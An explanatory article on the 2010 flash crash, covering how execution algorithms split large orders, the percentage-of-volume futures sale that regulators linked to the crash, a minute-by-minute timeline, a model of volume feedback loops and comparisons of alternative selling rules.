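# Execution algorithms with benign objectives as sources of market disruption: the 2010 flash crash

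## What does an execution algorithm do, and in what sense is its goal benign?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Traders call this the flash crash. A joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), attributed a central role to one computer program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures for a mutual fund group.

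That program was an execution algorithm, which carries out a trading decision that somebody has already made. It splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. Fund managers, banks and some ordinary companies routinely use such programs. The Bank for International Settlements' *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) estimated that they account for 10–20% of spot currency trading, or $200–400 billion a day.

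### How an order moves the price

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, which is the list of waiting buy and sell orders arranged by price. Traders send two basic kinds of order. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will meet that price, so it may never trade. A market order names only a quantity and trades at once against the best orders waiting on the other side, so the trader has no guarantee about the price.

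Suppose the book for an invented share looks like this:

| Shares wanted by buyers | Price | Shares offered by sellers |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 500 |
| | $10.02 | 600 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| 300 | $10.00 | |
| 500 | $9.99 | |
| 400 | $9.98 | |
| 800 | $9.95 | |

Someone who sells 100 shares with a market order gets $10.00 for each, and the best buying price stays where it was. Someone who sells 1,500 fills the buy orders for 300 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99 and 400 at $9.98, and sells the last 300 at $9.95. The average comes to about $9.98, and the next seller can get at most $9.95. That five-cent drop is price impact, the price change that an order itself causes. The price fell without any news about the company, because buyers at the higher prices wanted fewer shares than the seller had to sell.

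How far the price moves depends on market depth, the quantity of orders waiting at or near the current price. In the invented book, buyers want 1,200 shares within two cents of the best price. If every order were a tenth of its size, the same 1,500-share sale would use up all the listed buy orders and still be unfinished. Depth is easy to confuse with trading volume, and the difference matters a good deal in the 2010 case. Volume counts trades that have already happened, so it can be high while depth is low.

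In calm conditions, other traders soon fill the gap left by a large order by sending new limit orders. The Bank for International Settlements argues that when large orders arrive in slices, the speed of this refilling matters more than the depth at any one instant. Refilling depends on how other traders interpret the sale. They do not know who sold 1,500 shares or why. The seller may have bad news about the company or another 50,000 shares to sell, so a prudent buyer lowers the bid.

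An order can move the price even if it doesn't trade. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, measured how quoted prices shifted in the ten seconds after execution algorithms submitted orders in US shares. Orders priced to trade immediately moved quotes by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while orders that joined the queue on their own side of the book moved them by 0.84 basis points.

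### Why institutions split orders, and by what rules

A pension fund with a million of these invented shares to sell can't send one market order. It sells a little, lets the order book refill, and sells a little more. Brokers once did this by hand, but software now does most of the splitting. The industry calls the whole instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders.

Beason and Wahal had records of 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one brokerage firm between 2012 and 2016, so their averages give a fair idea of ordinary use. The mean parent order was worth $287,000, took 84 minutes and made up 4.8% of the trading in that share while it ran. It produced 126 child orders, but only 38 of them led to trades. The average cost, measured against the price when the order began, was about 7 basis points, or roughly $73 on every $100,000. The futures sale of May 2010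 was about 14,000 times as large as the mean parent order.

Splitting an order is also risky, because the market may move against the seller during the wait for reasons unrelated to the sale. Selling fast lowers the price the trader receives, selling slowly exposes the trader to this risk, and a trader whose pace depends on market conditions may not finish the sale. Every rule leaves the trader with at least one of these problems, and the main types of rule differ in which one.

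The simplest rule is to sell the order in equal slices over a set time. In an example from the Bank for International Settlements, a program that has to sell $60 million for yen in an hour sells about $1 million each minute. The order will finish on time, but the pattern is easy to spot. Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia (2012) point out in *Effective Trade Execution* that other traders can work out when the next slice is due and move their prices first. Most current versions therefore vary the timing at random.

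A second family of algorithms follows the volume that the trader expects over the day. Share trading tends to be heavy near the open and the close and light around midday, so the program sells more when it expects higher volume. Traders judge the result against the volume-weighted average price, which is the average of the day's prices, each weighted by the quantity traded at it. *An Optimal Control Strategy for Execution of Large Stock Orders Using LSTMs* (2023) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, this schedule is the best possible if volume is known in advance, and that equal slices are best if volume is also constant. Real volume is random, so the schedule is hard to match in practice, as *Optimal Execution in Intraday Energy Markets under Hawkes Processes with Transient Impact* (2025) notes.

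The percentage-of-volume rule trades a fixed share of what the whole market has just traded, called the participation rate, so it needs no forecast. At a rate of 10%, if the market trades 50,000 shares in a minute, the program sells about 5,000. It slows down in a quiet market and speeds up in a busy one, so nobody can say beforehand when it will finish. The rule is sensible as long as a busy market is also a deep one. Cesari and colleagues report that traders often add a price limit, beyond which the program stops, in case the market isn't deep. The 2010 program used a rule of this kind, with a participation rate of 9% of the previous minute's volume and, in the regulators' words, "without regard to price or time". That rate was not unusually high, as Lehalle (2013) calls 20% usual in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*.

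The last family measures the trade-off between price impact and waiting. It uses implementation shortfall, the difference between what an order was worth at the price when it began and what it fetched. In the invented order book, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $10.005, so 1,500 shares are worth $15,007.50. The market order brought in $14,972, a shortfall of $35.50. To plan a schedule, the program needs an estimate of its own price impact. One common formula, which Cesari and colleagues set out, makes the cost depend on the size of the order relative to average daily volume and on how much the price usually swings. The trader's aversion to risk then determines how fast the program trades. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) gives a recent version of the problem in which the portfolio manager fixes the share, the quantity and the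 deadline, and the program sets only how much to trade in each minute.

None of these rules needs machine learning. The percentage-of-volume rule, for example, does little more than repeatedly multiply recent trading volume by a fixed percentage. In 2020 the Bank for International Settlements found that currency dealers used machine learning sparingly, mostly to tune settings before trading began.

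### The other traders, and the links between markets

The mutual fund group sold E-minis, which are electronically traded futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was a little over $50,000 in May 2010, and settles in cash, so no shares change hands. Selling E-minis is a convenient hedge for a fund that owns a large portfolio of shares, because if the market falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. The exchange fills the orders with the best price first, and those at the same price in the order they arrived. The public can see the quantities waiting at the ten price levels on either side of the last trade.

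*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used the exchange's own record of every E-mini trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Fundamental traders, such as the mutual fund group, want to end with a larger or smaller position. The study counted an account as one if its net purchases or sales over a day came to at least 15% of everything it traded. Intermediaries buy and sell all day and end close to where they started, passing positions from one fundamental trader to another. The busiest intermediaries are the high-frequency traders, firms that trade very often by computer and hold only small positions for short times. The study put just 16 accounts in this class, and they accounted for about 34% of all trading volume on the three days before the crash. Trading records show only what an account bought and sold, so evidence of its motive has to come from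 other sources.

SPY is an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on stock exchanges like the shares of a single company. In 2010, according to the regulators' report as MarketWatch summarised it, SPY and the E-mini were the two most active share-index products in electronic trading. Because both follow the same index, their prices should move together, and traders can profit when they don't. If heavy selling pushes the E-mini half a percent below SPY, a trader can buy the E-mini, sell SPY and collect the difference when the gap closes. This trade, called cross-market arbitrage, supports the price of the E-mini and pushes down the price of SPY. Part of the selling that began in the futures market therefore reaches the stock market, although the original seller never sent an order there.

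Markets are coupled when trading in one changes prices and behaviour in another. Arbitrage is the clearest way this happens, and information is another. Kirilenko and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the E-mini contributes more than any other US index product to setting share prices, so traders in other markets have good reason to treat a fall in the E-mini as news. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the futures regulator, thought coupling explained much of what happened on 6 May. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he said that there was no single culprit and that arbitrageurs moving to other venues spread the disruption within minutes.

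### What "benign" means here

Programs with different goals send orders to the same order book. An execution algorithm either buys or sells a quantity that somebody else has chosen, then stops. A second kind of program trades for profit. Market-making programs offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices, while arbitrage programs look for price mismatches like the one between the E-mini and SPY. A third kind is designed to mislead other traders. The standard example is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders intending to cancel them before they trade, so that others see demand or supply that isn't there and move their prices.

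A benign objective here means a goal that does not include harming others, deceiving them, or profiting from moving the price. An ordinary execution algorithm meets this definition, but spoofing clearly does not. Beason and Wahal write that the four algorithms they studied all aim to trade the desired quantity as cheaply as possible, and note that they do not try to profit from quickly buying and reselling. Many programs that do seek trading profits also have benign objectives. A market maker, for example, aims to profit from the gap between its buying and selling prices rather than from moving either price.

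Execution algorithms are deliberately secretive, which makes it harder to call their goal benign. They use random timing and small slices largely to keep other traders from guessing the size of the parent order, and *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (2015) lists low detectability among the attractions of spreading an order over the day. Most of the child orders in Beason and Wahal's data never traded, so a high cancellation rate can't distinguish an honest algorithm from a spoofing one. The difference is whether the person behind the order is willing to trade at the price shown. An execution algorithm hides the total size, but each order it sends is a real offer. That seems enough to separate it from spoofing, though the distinction depends on intentions, which an order book doesn't show.

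It also matters whose goal is in question. The fund wanted a hedge. MarketWatch identified the firm widely blamed for the sale as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. A firm in that position would say so whether or not it was true, but its incentives support the claim. A fund that still owns the shares it is trying to protect loses money on every contract it sells too cheaply and gains nothing from a crash halfway through the sale. The designers of percentage-of-volume rules meant them to keep price impact low. The program's code contained neither purpose, only a quantity to sell, a participation rate and an instruction to keep selling.

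So "benign" means only that the objective includes no aim to harm the market, not that it includes any concern for it. Even the more elaborate programs that minimise implementation shortfall count only the price impact that the client pays for. If a sale lowers the price of SPY, or of shares in a company the client doesn't own, the calculation omits other investors' losses. A program that follows volume alone omits the client's losses as well.

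An execution algorithm's action channel, the set of things it can do to the world, consists of sending and cancelling orders. It cannot move money between accounts, publish a rumour or change the rules of the exchange, and its user can restrict it further with limits on price and volume. Spoofing programs and market makers' programs act through the same channel. The exchange matches orders by price, size and time of arrival, regardless of why they were sent, so a sale of 1,500 shares into the invented book above takes the price to $9.95 whether the seller is a pension fund or a fraudster.

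## What happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010?

The sale began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on a Thursday, when share prices had already been falling for hours. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, reconstructed what followed. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page carries their preliminary findings of 18 May 2010 and their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on 30 September. The final report became the standard account. Its explanation of what set off the crash drew on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom worked for the CFTC, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

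### The market at 2:30 p.m.

Investors that day feared that the Greek government would default on its debts. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) lists signs of worry in several markets. The yearly cost of insuring Greek government debt rose from about 8.4% to 9.4% of the sum insured. The euro began to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen shortly after 1:00 p.m., and investors moved money into gold and US government bonds. The VIX, an index of how widely options traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, had averaged less than 20 earlier in the year. It opened at 25.88 that day and stood at 31.71 by 2:30 p.m. *Preliminary Findings* still describes the market's decline up to that point as significant but not extraordinary.

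The E-mini fell about 15 points in the half hour before the program began selling, from 1,143 at 2:00 p.m. to 1,127.75, which was about 3% below the previous day's settlement price.

Trading was heavy, but market depth was low. According to the final report, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. The mutual fund group was about to sell $4.1 billion, which was roughly two-thirds of the waiting buy orders in the morning but one and a half times the amount left by mid-afternoon. A seller can still complete an order of that size if new buyers keep arriving, but according to Chilton, sellers were already having trouble finding buyers by then. In another warning sign, price swings in more than 200 shares set off an automatic slowdown on the New York Stock Exchange between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m.

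### The order and the seller

The group's hedge required selling 75,000 E-mini contracts. Under its 9% rule, if 40,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell about 3,600 in the next, whether the E-mini was at 1,120 or 1,060. Nobody had set a price at which the program should stop selling or a minimum time for completing the sale.

According to the final report, as quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, only two single-day E-mini sales in the previous twelve months had been as large or larger, and the same firm had made one of them. On that occasion its traders entered some orders by hand over the course of the day and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. They took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, or at most 250 a minute. On 6 May the program sold the same number in about 19 minutes, or nearly 4,000 a minute.

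That comparison is good evidence that the size of the order alone did not make it disruptive. However, the two days may have differed in other ways, and the state of the market on 6 May clearly affected the speed of the sale. The CFTC and SEC staff calculated that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was about ten times its average for that half hour over the previous 30 days. With a tenth of the volume, a 9% rule would have needed around three hours to sell 75,000 contracts, rather than the 19 minutes it took on 6 May. Someone used to ordinary trading might therefore have thought the rule cautious.

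In May, the regulators' staff found no evidence that a mistyped order, hackers or terrorists had set off the crash, though they could not completely rule these out. They did notice the seller, whose account was among the ten most active in the E-mini between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. The other nine accounts had both bought and sold, but this one had only sold. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, described the account to a congressional subcommittee on 11 May without saying whose it was, because US law generally forbids the regulator to disclose such details about a trader.

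The name Waddell & Reed came from journalists. Barr (2010), in *Last week’s flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*, reported on 14 May that Reuters had identified the firm as a big seller of futures during the crash, and that the firm said it was only hedging against falling share prices. After the final report came out, Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May’s flash crash* based the identification on internal documents from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Newsday's *Large trader led to May 6 stock market plunge* attributed the same name to an anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation. The identification is therefore unofficial but fairly secure, particularly as the firm's explanation matches the hedge that the regulators described.

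### The fall, from 2:32 to 2:45:28

The prices below come from Kirilenko and colleagues and from the preliminary report of the CFTC and SEC. The third column shows how far the E-mini was from its price at 2:32 p.m.

| Eastern time | E-mini price | Change from 2:32 p.m. | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 1,143.00 | +1.4% | |
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | – | The program starts selling |
| 2:40 | 1,113.00 | −1.3% | |
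| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | −6.4% | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | −6.3% | Trading resumes |
| 2:50 | 1,096.00 | −2.8% | |
| 2:53 | 1,118.00 | −0.9% | The program has finished (about 2:51) |
| 3:06 | 1,123.75 | −0.4% | |
| Day's settlement | 1,122.50 | −0.5% | |

The price fell slowly at first. The E-mini lost just under 15 points in the first eight minutes, about as much as in the half hour before the sale. Buyers were still taking what the program sold. According to the final report, they included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, fundamental buyers, and arbitrageurs who passed the selling pressure to the stock market by selling SPY or individual shares.

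Many other traders were selling at the same time as the program. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the accounts they classed as fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, about 15 times their usual figure for those minutes. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the contracts sold in that period, worth $1.9 billion.

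The plunge began at about 2:41 p.m. The E-mini fell 57 points from its 2:40 level in under six minutes, more than five times as fast as in the first phase. A trader watching only the best buying and selling prices would have had little warning of how the plunge would end. CFTC and SEC staff found that the gap between those prices stayed at its normal 0.25 points, the smallest the exchange allows, until roughly 2:45. But the quantities traders were offering to buy and sell were shrinking. Most of the loss of liquidity came between 2:42 and 2:45, when several accounts belonging to some of the most active traders stopped trading.

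By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million, remained in the book. This was less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At its average pace up to then, the program alone could have sold that many contracts in under half a minute, and there were many other sellers.

In the final drop, at 2:45:27, several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the E-mini fell 12.75 points. They sold only about 1.5% as many contracts as the program's order, but the price fell nearly as far as it had in the first eight minutes of the program's sale. Measured to its low of 1,056, the E-mini fell 6.4%. The 5.1% often given in accounts of the crash covers only the fall to 1,070, the price just before this final drop.

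### The pause and the recovery

At 2:45:28 the next trade would have taken place another 6.5 points lower, which triggered CME Group's Stop Logic safeguard. Many traders leave stop-loss orders with the exchange, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic checks for this and pauses all trading for five seconds if the resulting trades would move the E-mini by more than six points. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause. If the new orders have not closed the price gap, the system extends the pause by another five seconds.

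On 6 May a single trading pause was enough to stop the decline. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. with 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75, slightly above the low. The price wavered for five seconds and then rose quickly. By 3:06 p.m. it was four points below its level when the program started.

CME Group (2010) credited the rally to the pause, which it said gave traders time to supply badly needed orders. The company had built the safeguard and so had an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it, since the price fell until the pause and rose within seconds of its end. Even without the pause, though, prices 6% lower might have drawn in buyers. The order book also took longer than the five-second pause to return to normal. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually 0.25 points, reached nearly 3 points after trading resumed and did not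 settle back until 2:50:40.

The safeguard had already interrupted trading in share-index futures 28 times from 2007 to 2009, mostly in 2008 during the financial crisis, but it had not done so in 2010 until 6 May.

The program kept selling as the price recovered. It had about 40,000 contracts left when trading resumed and finished at around 2:51 p.m., so it sold more than half of the order after the low. It also sold faster, going from an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall to roughly 7,000 a minute afterwards. Any explanation that blames the program for the crash has to account for the fact that it sold fastest during the rebound.

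The timing was bad for the fund group too. Any contract it sold at the reopening price of 1,056.75 had lost $3,350 by 3:06. By then, the shares the hedge was meant to protect were worth nearly as much as when the sale began, so the hedge had almost no loss to offset.

### The scale of the disruption

The main share indices reached their lows between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell to 9,872.57, about 995 points or 9% below its previous close. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this as the index's largest intraday fall in points up to then. The Dow ended the day down 3.2% and the E-mini settled down 3.6%, so the closing prices alone would have suggested an ordinary bad day.

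Some individual shares and exchange-traded funds fell much further, and kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. According to the final report, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some of these securities sold for a few cents or less. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator later cancelled these trades, which made up about 0.3% of all share trades in those 20 minutes.

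The 60% threshold was higher than usual. The CFTC and SEC staff noted that in smaller incidents involving one or a few securities, exchanges typically cancelled trades that were 10% to 20% off. Their figures for the same 20 minutes show about 87,000 trades at prices between 10% and 60% below those at 2:40. Those trades stood, so the sellers kept their losses even though most prices recovered within half an hour.

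## Why can selling a fixed share of volume feed on itself?

The program set its selling rate based only on the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute. That number included the program's own sales and the trades that followed when intermediaries resold the contracts they had bought from it. Selling therefore raised volume, and higher volume made the program sell more. Whether such a loop dies away or keeps growing depends on how large a share of volume the program takes and how often each contract changes hands afterwards.

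### The loop, minute by minute

Let q(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and V(t) the number the whole market trades in that minute. With a participation rate of r, the rule is:

q(t) = r × V(t−1)

Programs that trade a fixed share of volume are ordinary products. The trading software company CQG describes one that sizes each order from the volume traded since it last ran. If 100 contracts have traded in that time and the rate is 5%, the next order is for at most 5 contracts.

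Market volume has three parts. Some trading would have happened anyway, and we can call this background volume B. The program's own sales come on top of it. Then there is re-trading, because intermediaries soon sell on what they buy from the program, often to other intermediaries. If intermediaries re-trade each contract m times within the minute, then:

V(t) = B + (1 + m) × q(t)

Putting the two equations together gives the program's sales in the next minute:

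q(t+1) = rB + r(1 + m) × q(t)

The factor r(1 + m) is the loop's gain, g, which is the number of extra contracts the program will sell next minute for each extra contract it sells now. If g is 0.54 and the program sells an extra 100 contracts, it will sell about 54 more the next minute, 29 the minute after that, then 16, and so on, for a total of about 217 including the original 100. When g is below 1, these extra sales shrink each minute, and the program's sales settle at rB/(1 − g) a minute. When g is above 1, the extra sales grow each minute, and the program sells faster until the order runs out.

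The table works this through for a participation rate of 9%, background volume of 20,000 contracts a minute and an order of 75,000 contracts.

| Re-trades per contract (m) | Gain (g) | Sales per minute once settled | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | about 1,980 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | about 3,900 | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 18,000 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | never settle | 7 minutes |

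The gain reaches 1 when m is about 10.1, and from that point sales never level off. But because the order is limited in size, a strong loop with a gain below 1 finishes it almost as quickly. With nine re-trades, for example, sales are rising toward 18,000 a minute but have reached only about 11,700 by the tenth minute, when the order is nearly finished.

Ten re-trades in a minute is a lot. Suppose a fraction p of the people who buy one of these contracts sell it again at once. Each contract then re-trades p/(1 − p) times on average, so m exceeds 10.1 only if p exceeds 91%, which means fewer than 9% of buyers keep what they buy. This figure matches the participation rate because the loop runs away when the program's share of trading is larger than the share of buyers who keep their contracts.

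A higher participation rate therefore makes the loop much easier to set off. At 20%, the rate Lehalle calls usual, four re-trades are enough. Two funds that each sell 9% of volume have the same effect as one fund selling 18%, even if neither knows about the other, and the limit falls to about 4.6. A designer could exclude the program's own sales from the volume count, but the program would still count the re-trades, which look like any other trades. At 9%, this would raise the limit only from 10.1 to 11.1.

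Re-trading by itself does not push the price down, since every re-trade has a buyer as well as a seller. The harm comes from the program, which sells faster in response to the extra volume.

### How far this explains 2010

Lehalle described a version of the loop that runs through two markets. Market makers buy E-minis from the program and, because the day is volatile, offset the risk by selling a matching basket of shares. Other market makers buy most of those shares and offset their own risk by selling E-minis. Part of the program's sale therefore comes back to the futures market as new volume, which the program counts.

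The mechanism makes sense, but Lehalle's claim that it becomes explosive with quite modest re-trading doesn't follow from his formula. The formula sets the next minute's sales at 8% of the sum of ordinary volume and N times the current minute's sales, where N measures how much the sales are re-traded. Sales grow without limit only if N is above 12.5. Lehalle's examples set N at 1.1 and 2, which would leave sales about 10% and 19% above their level without feedback. The two-market route would bring m above 10.1 only if market makers passed on more than 95% of what they bought at every step.

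The model in the table is only an illustration, and it omits some of the most important features of 6 May. It holds background volume B constant, whereas in the real market many frightened people were selling for their own reasons. Their selling raises B, and the program's sales then rise in proportion even if nobody re-trades a single contract. Even a careful trader can therefore sell faster than planned. For example, *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* sets the participation rate by dividing the order by the volume that usually trades before the deadline, so that the program finishes on time on an average day. On a day as busy as 6 May, the same rate finishes the order far ahead of schedule.

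The model also leaves out price. Lower prices may weaken the loop by attracting buyers who intend to keep their contracts, or strengthen it by triggering stop-loss orders, which add to volume. Intermediaries may also withdraw, as several did after 2:42 p.m. That reduces re-trading, which slows the program, but it leaves fewer buyers for whatever the program still sells.

We can't infer the strength of the loop from the program's selling speed, because panic volume could also have raised that speed. The program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall, which at 9% of volume implies market volume of about 29,000 a minute. The model produces that figure either with background volume of 26,000 contracts a minute and no re-trading, or with 13,000 and five re-trades of each contract the program sold.

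However, figures from the regulators' final report allow a rough upper limit on the loop's average strength. If the program was meeting its target, the 35,000 contracts it sold between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. imply total volume of about 390,000. Fundamental sellers, including the program, sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, so total volume was less than five times their net sales. If every other trade in those minutes was a re-trade of one of their contracts, and the program's contracts circulated as much as the rest, then m averaged about 3.9 and the gain was about 0.44. A loop of that strength would make the program sell roughly 60% faster than it would with no re-trading, but its selling would not accelerate without limit. These are averages over 13 minutes, so contracts may have circulated much faster in particular minutes.

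Traders who use forecasts instead of the last minute's volume don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Spatio-Temporal Autoregressions for High Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (2025), which ranks percentage-of-volume programs among the most widely used on execution desks, describes one that predicts volume over the next five minutes and trades, for example, 10% of the prediction. When the prediction is too high, the orders are too large and their price impact grows. A forecast that relies on recent volume will tend to be too high in this situation, because the program's own trades and the re-trades have inflated its data. Testing the program on historical data won't reveal this feedback, because recorded volume doesn't change in response to the program's trades.

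### Volume is not depth

Even without the feedback loop, a percentage-of-volume rule would have had a serious fault on 6 May. It measures recent trading volume, but a seller needs to know how much more buyers are willing to buy.

Re-trading raises volume without adding buyers who want to keep what they buy. A contract that passes through five intermediaries adds five trades to the volume figures, but the market still needs someone who wants to hold it. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2022) summarises how this may have worked in 2010. High-frequency traders absorbed most of the large sale, then reached their limits on holdings or losses and began to sell too. According to some of the research it cites, these firms then traded repeatedly with one another, which raised volume without adding real liquidity and so made large sell orders go through faster.

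Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold an average of about $146 million of futures a minute. One minute's sales at that rate equaled 2.4% of the buy orders waiting early in the day, about 5.5% of those waiting at 2:30, and more than two and a half times those left at 2:45:28. The ratio of a minute's sales to waiting buy orders therefore rose about a hundredfold between early in the day and 2:45:28, even though the program's participation rate was 9% throughout.

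That comparison needs some care, because new buy orders keep arriving and the program did manage to sell its contracts. But once a minute's sales exceed all the buy orders in the book, the price depends almost entirely on how fast buyers replace their orders, and past trading volume is a poor guide to that.

An ordinary estimate of price impact would not have helped much either. In normal markets, a large order moves the price a lot at the start and less as the order continues. Traders often approximate this with a square-root law, under which selling twice as much moves the price only about 41% further. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) tried to reproduce this pattern in a simulated order book. Its test order equalled 10% of an hour's volume, and a program traded it over ten minutes in small, evenly timed slices. At first, each event in the simulation depended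 only on the current state of the book, and price impact grew in proportion to the quantity traded. The price also stayed where the order had left it.

The researchers then added a mechanism through which past trades affect later orders, and tuned it so that the price partly recovered after the order ended, as it does in real markets. Because of this tuning, the match with real markets is not an independent test of the theory. It does show that price impact depends on how other traders respond over time as well as on the orders in the book.

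On 6 May, by contrast, the E-mini's fall sped up sharply after about 2:41 p.m. A program using a cost formula fitted to calmer days would have predicted that each further contract sold would push the price down by less, when the effect was actually growing.

### The same fall under other rules

The next table compares how four rules would handle an order to sell 75,000 contracts during a hypothetical five-minute fall in price, in which volume rises while the buy orders disappear. The time-sliced rule spreads the order evenly over five hours. The price-limit rule sells 9% of volume but stops when the price is below 1,100. The depth rule also sells 9% of volume, but never more than 5% of the buy orders waiting.

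| Minute | Price | Volume in previous minute | Buy orders waiting | 9% of volume | Time-sliced | With price limit | With depth cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,125 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1,800 | 250 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,120 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2,700 | 250 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 4,500 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,090 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 7,200 | 250 | 0 | 100 |
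| 5 | 1,060 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | | | | 25,200 | 1,250 | 9,000 | 3,350 |

The plain 9% rule sells the most when there are the fewest buyers. In the fifth minute, it calls for selling nine times as many contracts as the whole order book can absorb.

Time-slicing breaks the loop completely, because volume no longer affects the pace. But it also ignores depth, and it sells slowly here only because the order has five hours to run. With a deadline of 20 minutes, the same rule would sell 3,750 contracts every minute, nearly four times the size of the book at the end.

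A quiet market can expose the same weakness. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) tested a time-sliced trader in a simulated order book. The trader had to use market orders as well as limit orders to finish by its deadline. In the first version of the experiment, its trades came to about 182% of the market's volume, and the researchers had to increase other trading to bring that down to a normal share. A percentage-of-volume rule would have slowed down automatically in such a market, which is a large part of its appeal.

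The price limit works, but it stops the selling abruptly. The program sells 4,500 contracts at 1,110 and then none, leaving 88% of the fund's hedge undone in a falling market, which may be the situation the fund most wanted to guard against. A more gradual rule reduces the participation rate as the price falls. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, offers a program that does this. In its example of a sale, the program takes only 1% of volume when the price is below $98 and at most 20%, however far the price rises above $102. Selling less as the price falls counteracts the loop, but it also leaves more of the order unsold if the fall is permanent.

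The depth cap addresses the problem most directly, and it makes the program sell least when the book is thinnest. But some of the waiting orders may be spoofs, and real ones can disappear before the program reaches them. The cap could also slow the program unnecessarily when the book looks thin but refills quickly.

A program can also wait for buyers by placing its slices as limit orders above the best buying price, which does not use up the buy orders in the book. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) proposes a percentage-of-volume program that does this. It puts each waiting order at the price of an order that has just arrived, on the reasoning that somebody has judged that price worth offering. The program therefore does not have to predict where its orders will trade. In a crash, though, the newest sell orders may come from people who are lowering their prices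 in a hurry, and a program that copies them could lower its prices too.

In the table, the market is the same whichever rule is selling. A program that sold less would presumably have left more buy orders in the book, and conditions in the later minutes might not have become so bad. Showing this would require letting the program's orders change the market.

### What happens when the orders move the market

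In a simulated market, researchers can run the same sale many times and change one setting at a time. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) does this with a seller much like the 2010 program. Its traders are based on those in the simulated E-mini market from *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012). At full scale, that market has about 11,000 traders, including 320 market makers and 16 high-frequency traders, but Paulin and colleagues ran it at a fraction of that size to save computing time. The traders place orders at random intervals according to simple rules, and none of them learns or forecasts.

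The seller sends market orders, each capped at a fixed percentage of the previous minute's volume. Paulin and colleagues tried 77 combinations of the cap and the average interval between orders, which ranged from one to 60 seconds, and ran each combination 100 times. They counted a crash whenever the price fell by more than 5% within five minutes. Crashes became more likely as the cap rose and, at every cap, as the orders came closer together. For each interval, crashes almost never happened below a certain cap.

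With a 9% cap and an order every ten seconds, the simulated price crashed about two minutes after the selling began. This supports the official account of 2010 less than it appears to, because the simulated seller could sell a much larger share of volume than the real program aimed for. Six orders a minute, each as large as 9% of the last minute's volume, can add up to 54% of that volume, which is six times the real program's target. In the simple model above, a participation rate of 54% makes the loop run away once intermediaries re-trade each contract about 0.85 times. Paulin and colleagues had no data on how often the real program sent orders, and they chose the ten-second interval because it seemed reasonable given their results. Their experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a 9% rule than about the general relationship, in which the share sold per minute matters more than the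 size of each order.

They also ran a test in which they matched the seller's activity to that of 2010. In this test, the price crashed roughly half an hour after the selling began, just after the buy orders had almost run out, and recovered when the seller had finished. In 2010 the order book also thinned before the price crashed and rebounded, but the price recovered while the program was still selling, and selling faster than at any other time that afternoon. The simulation therefore lacks whatever brought buyers back in 2010.

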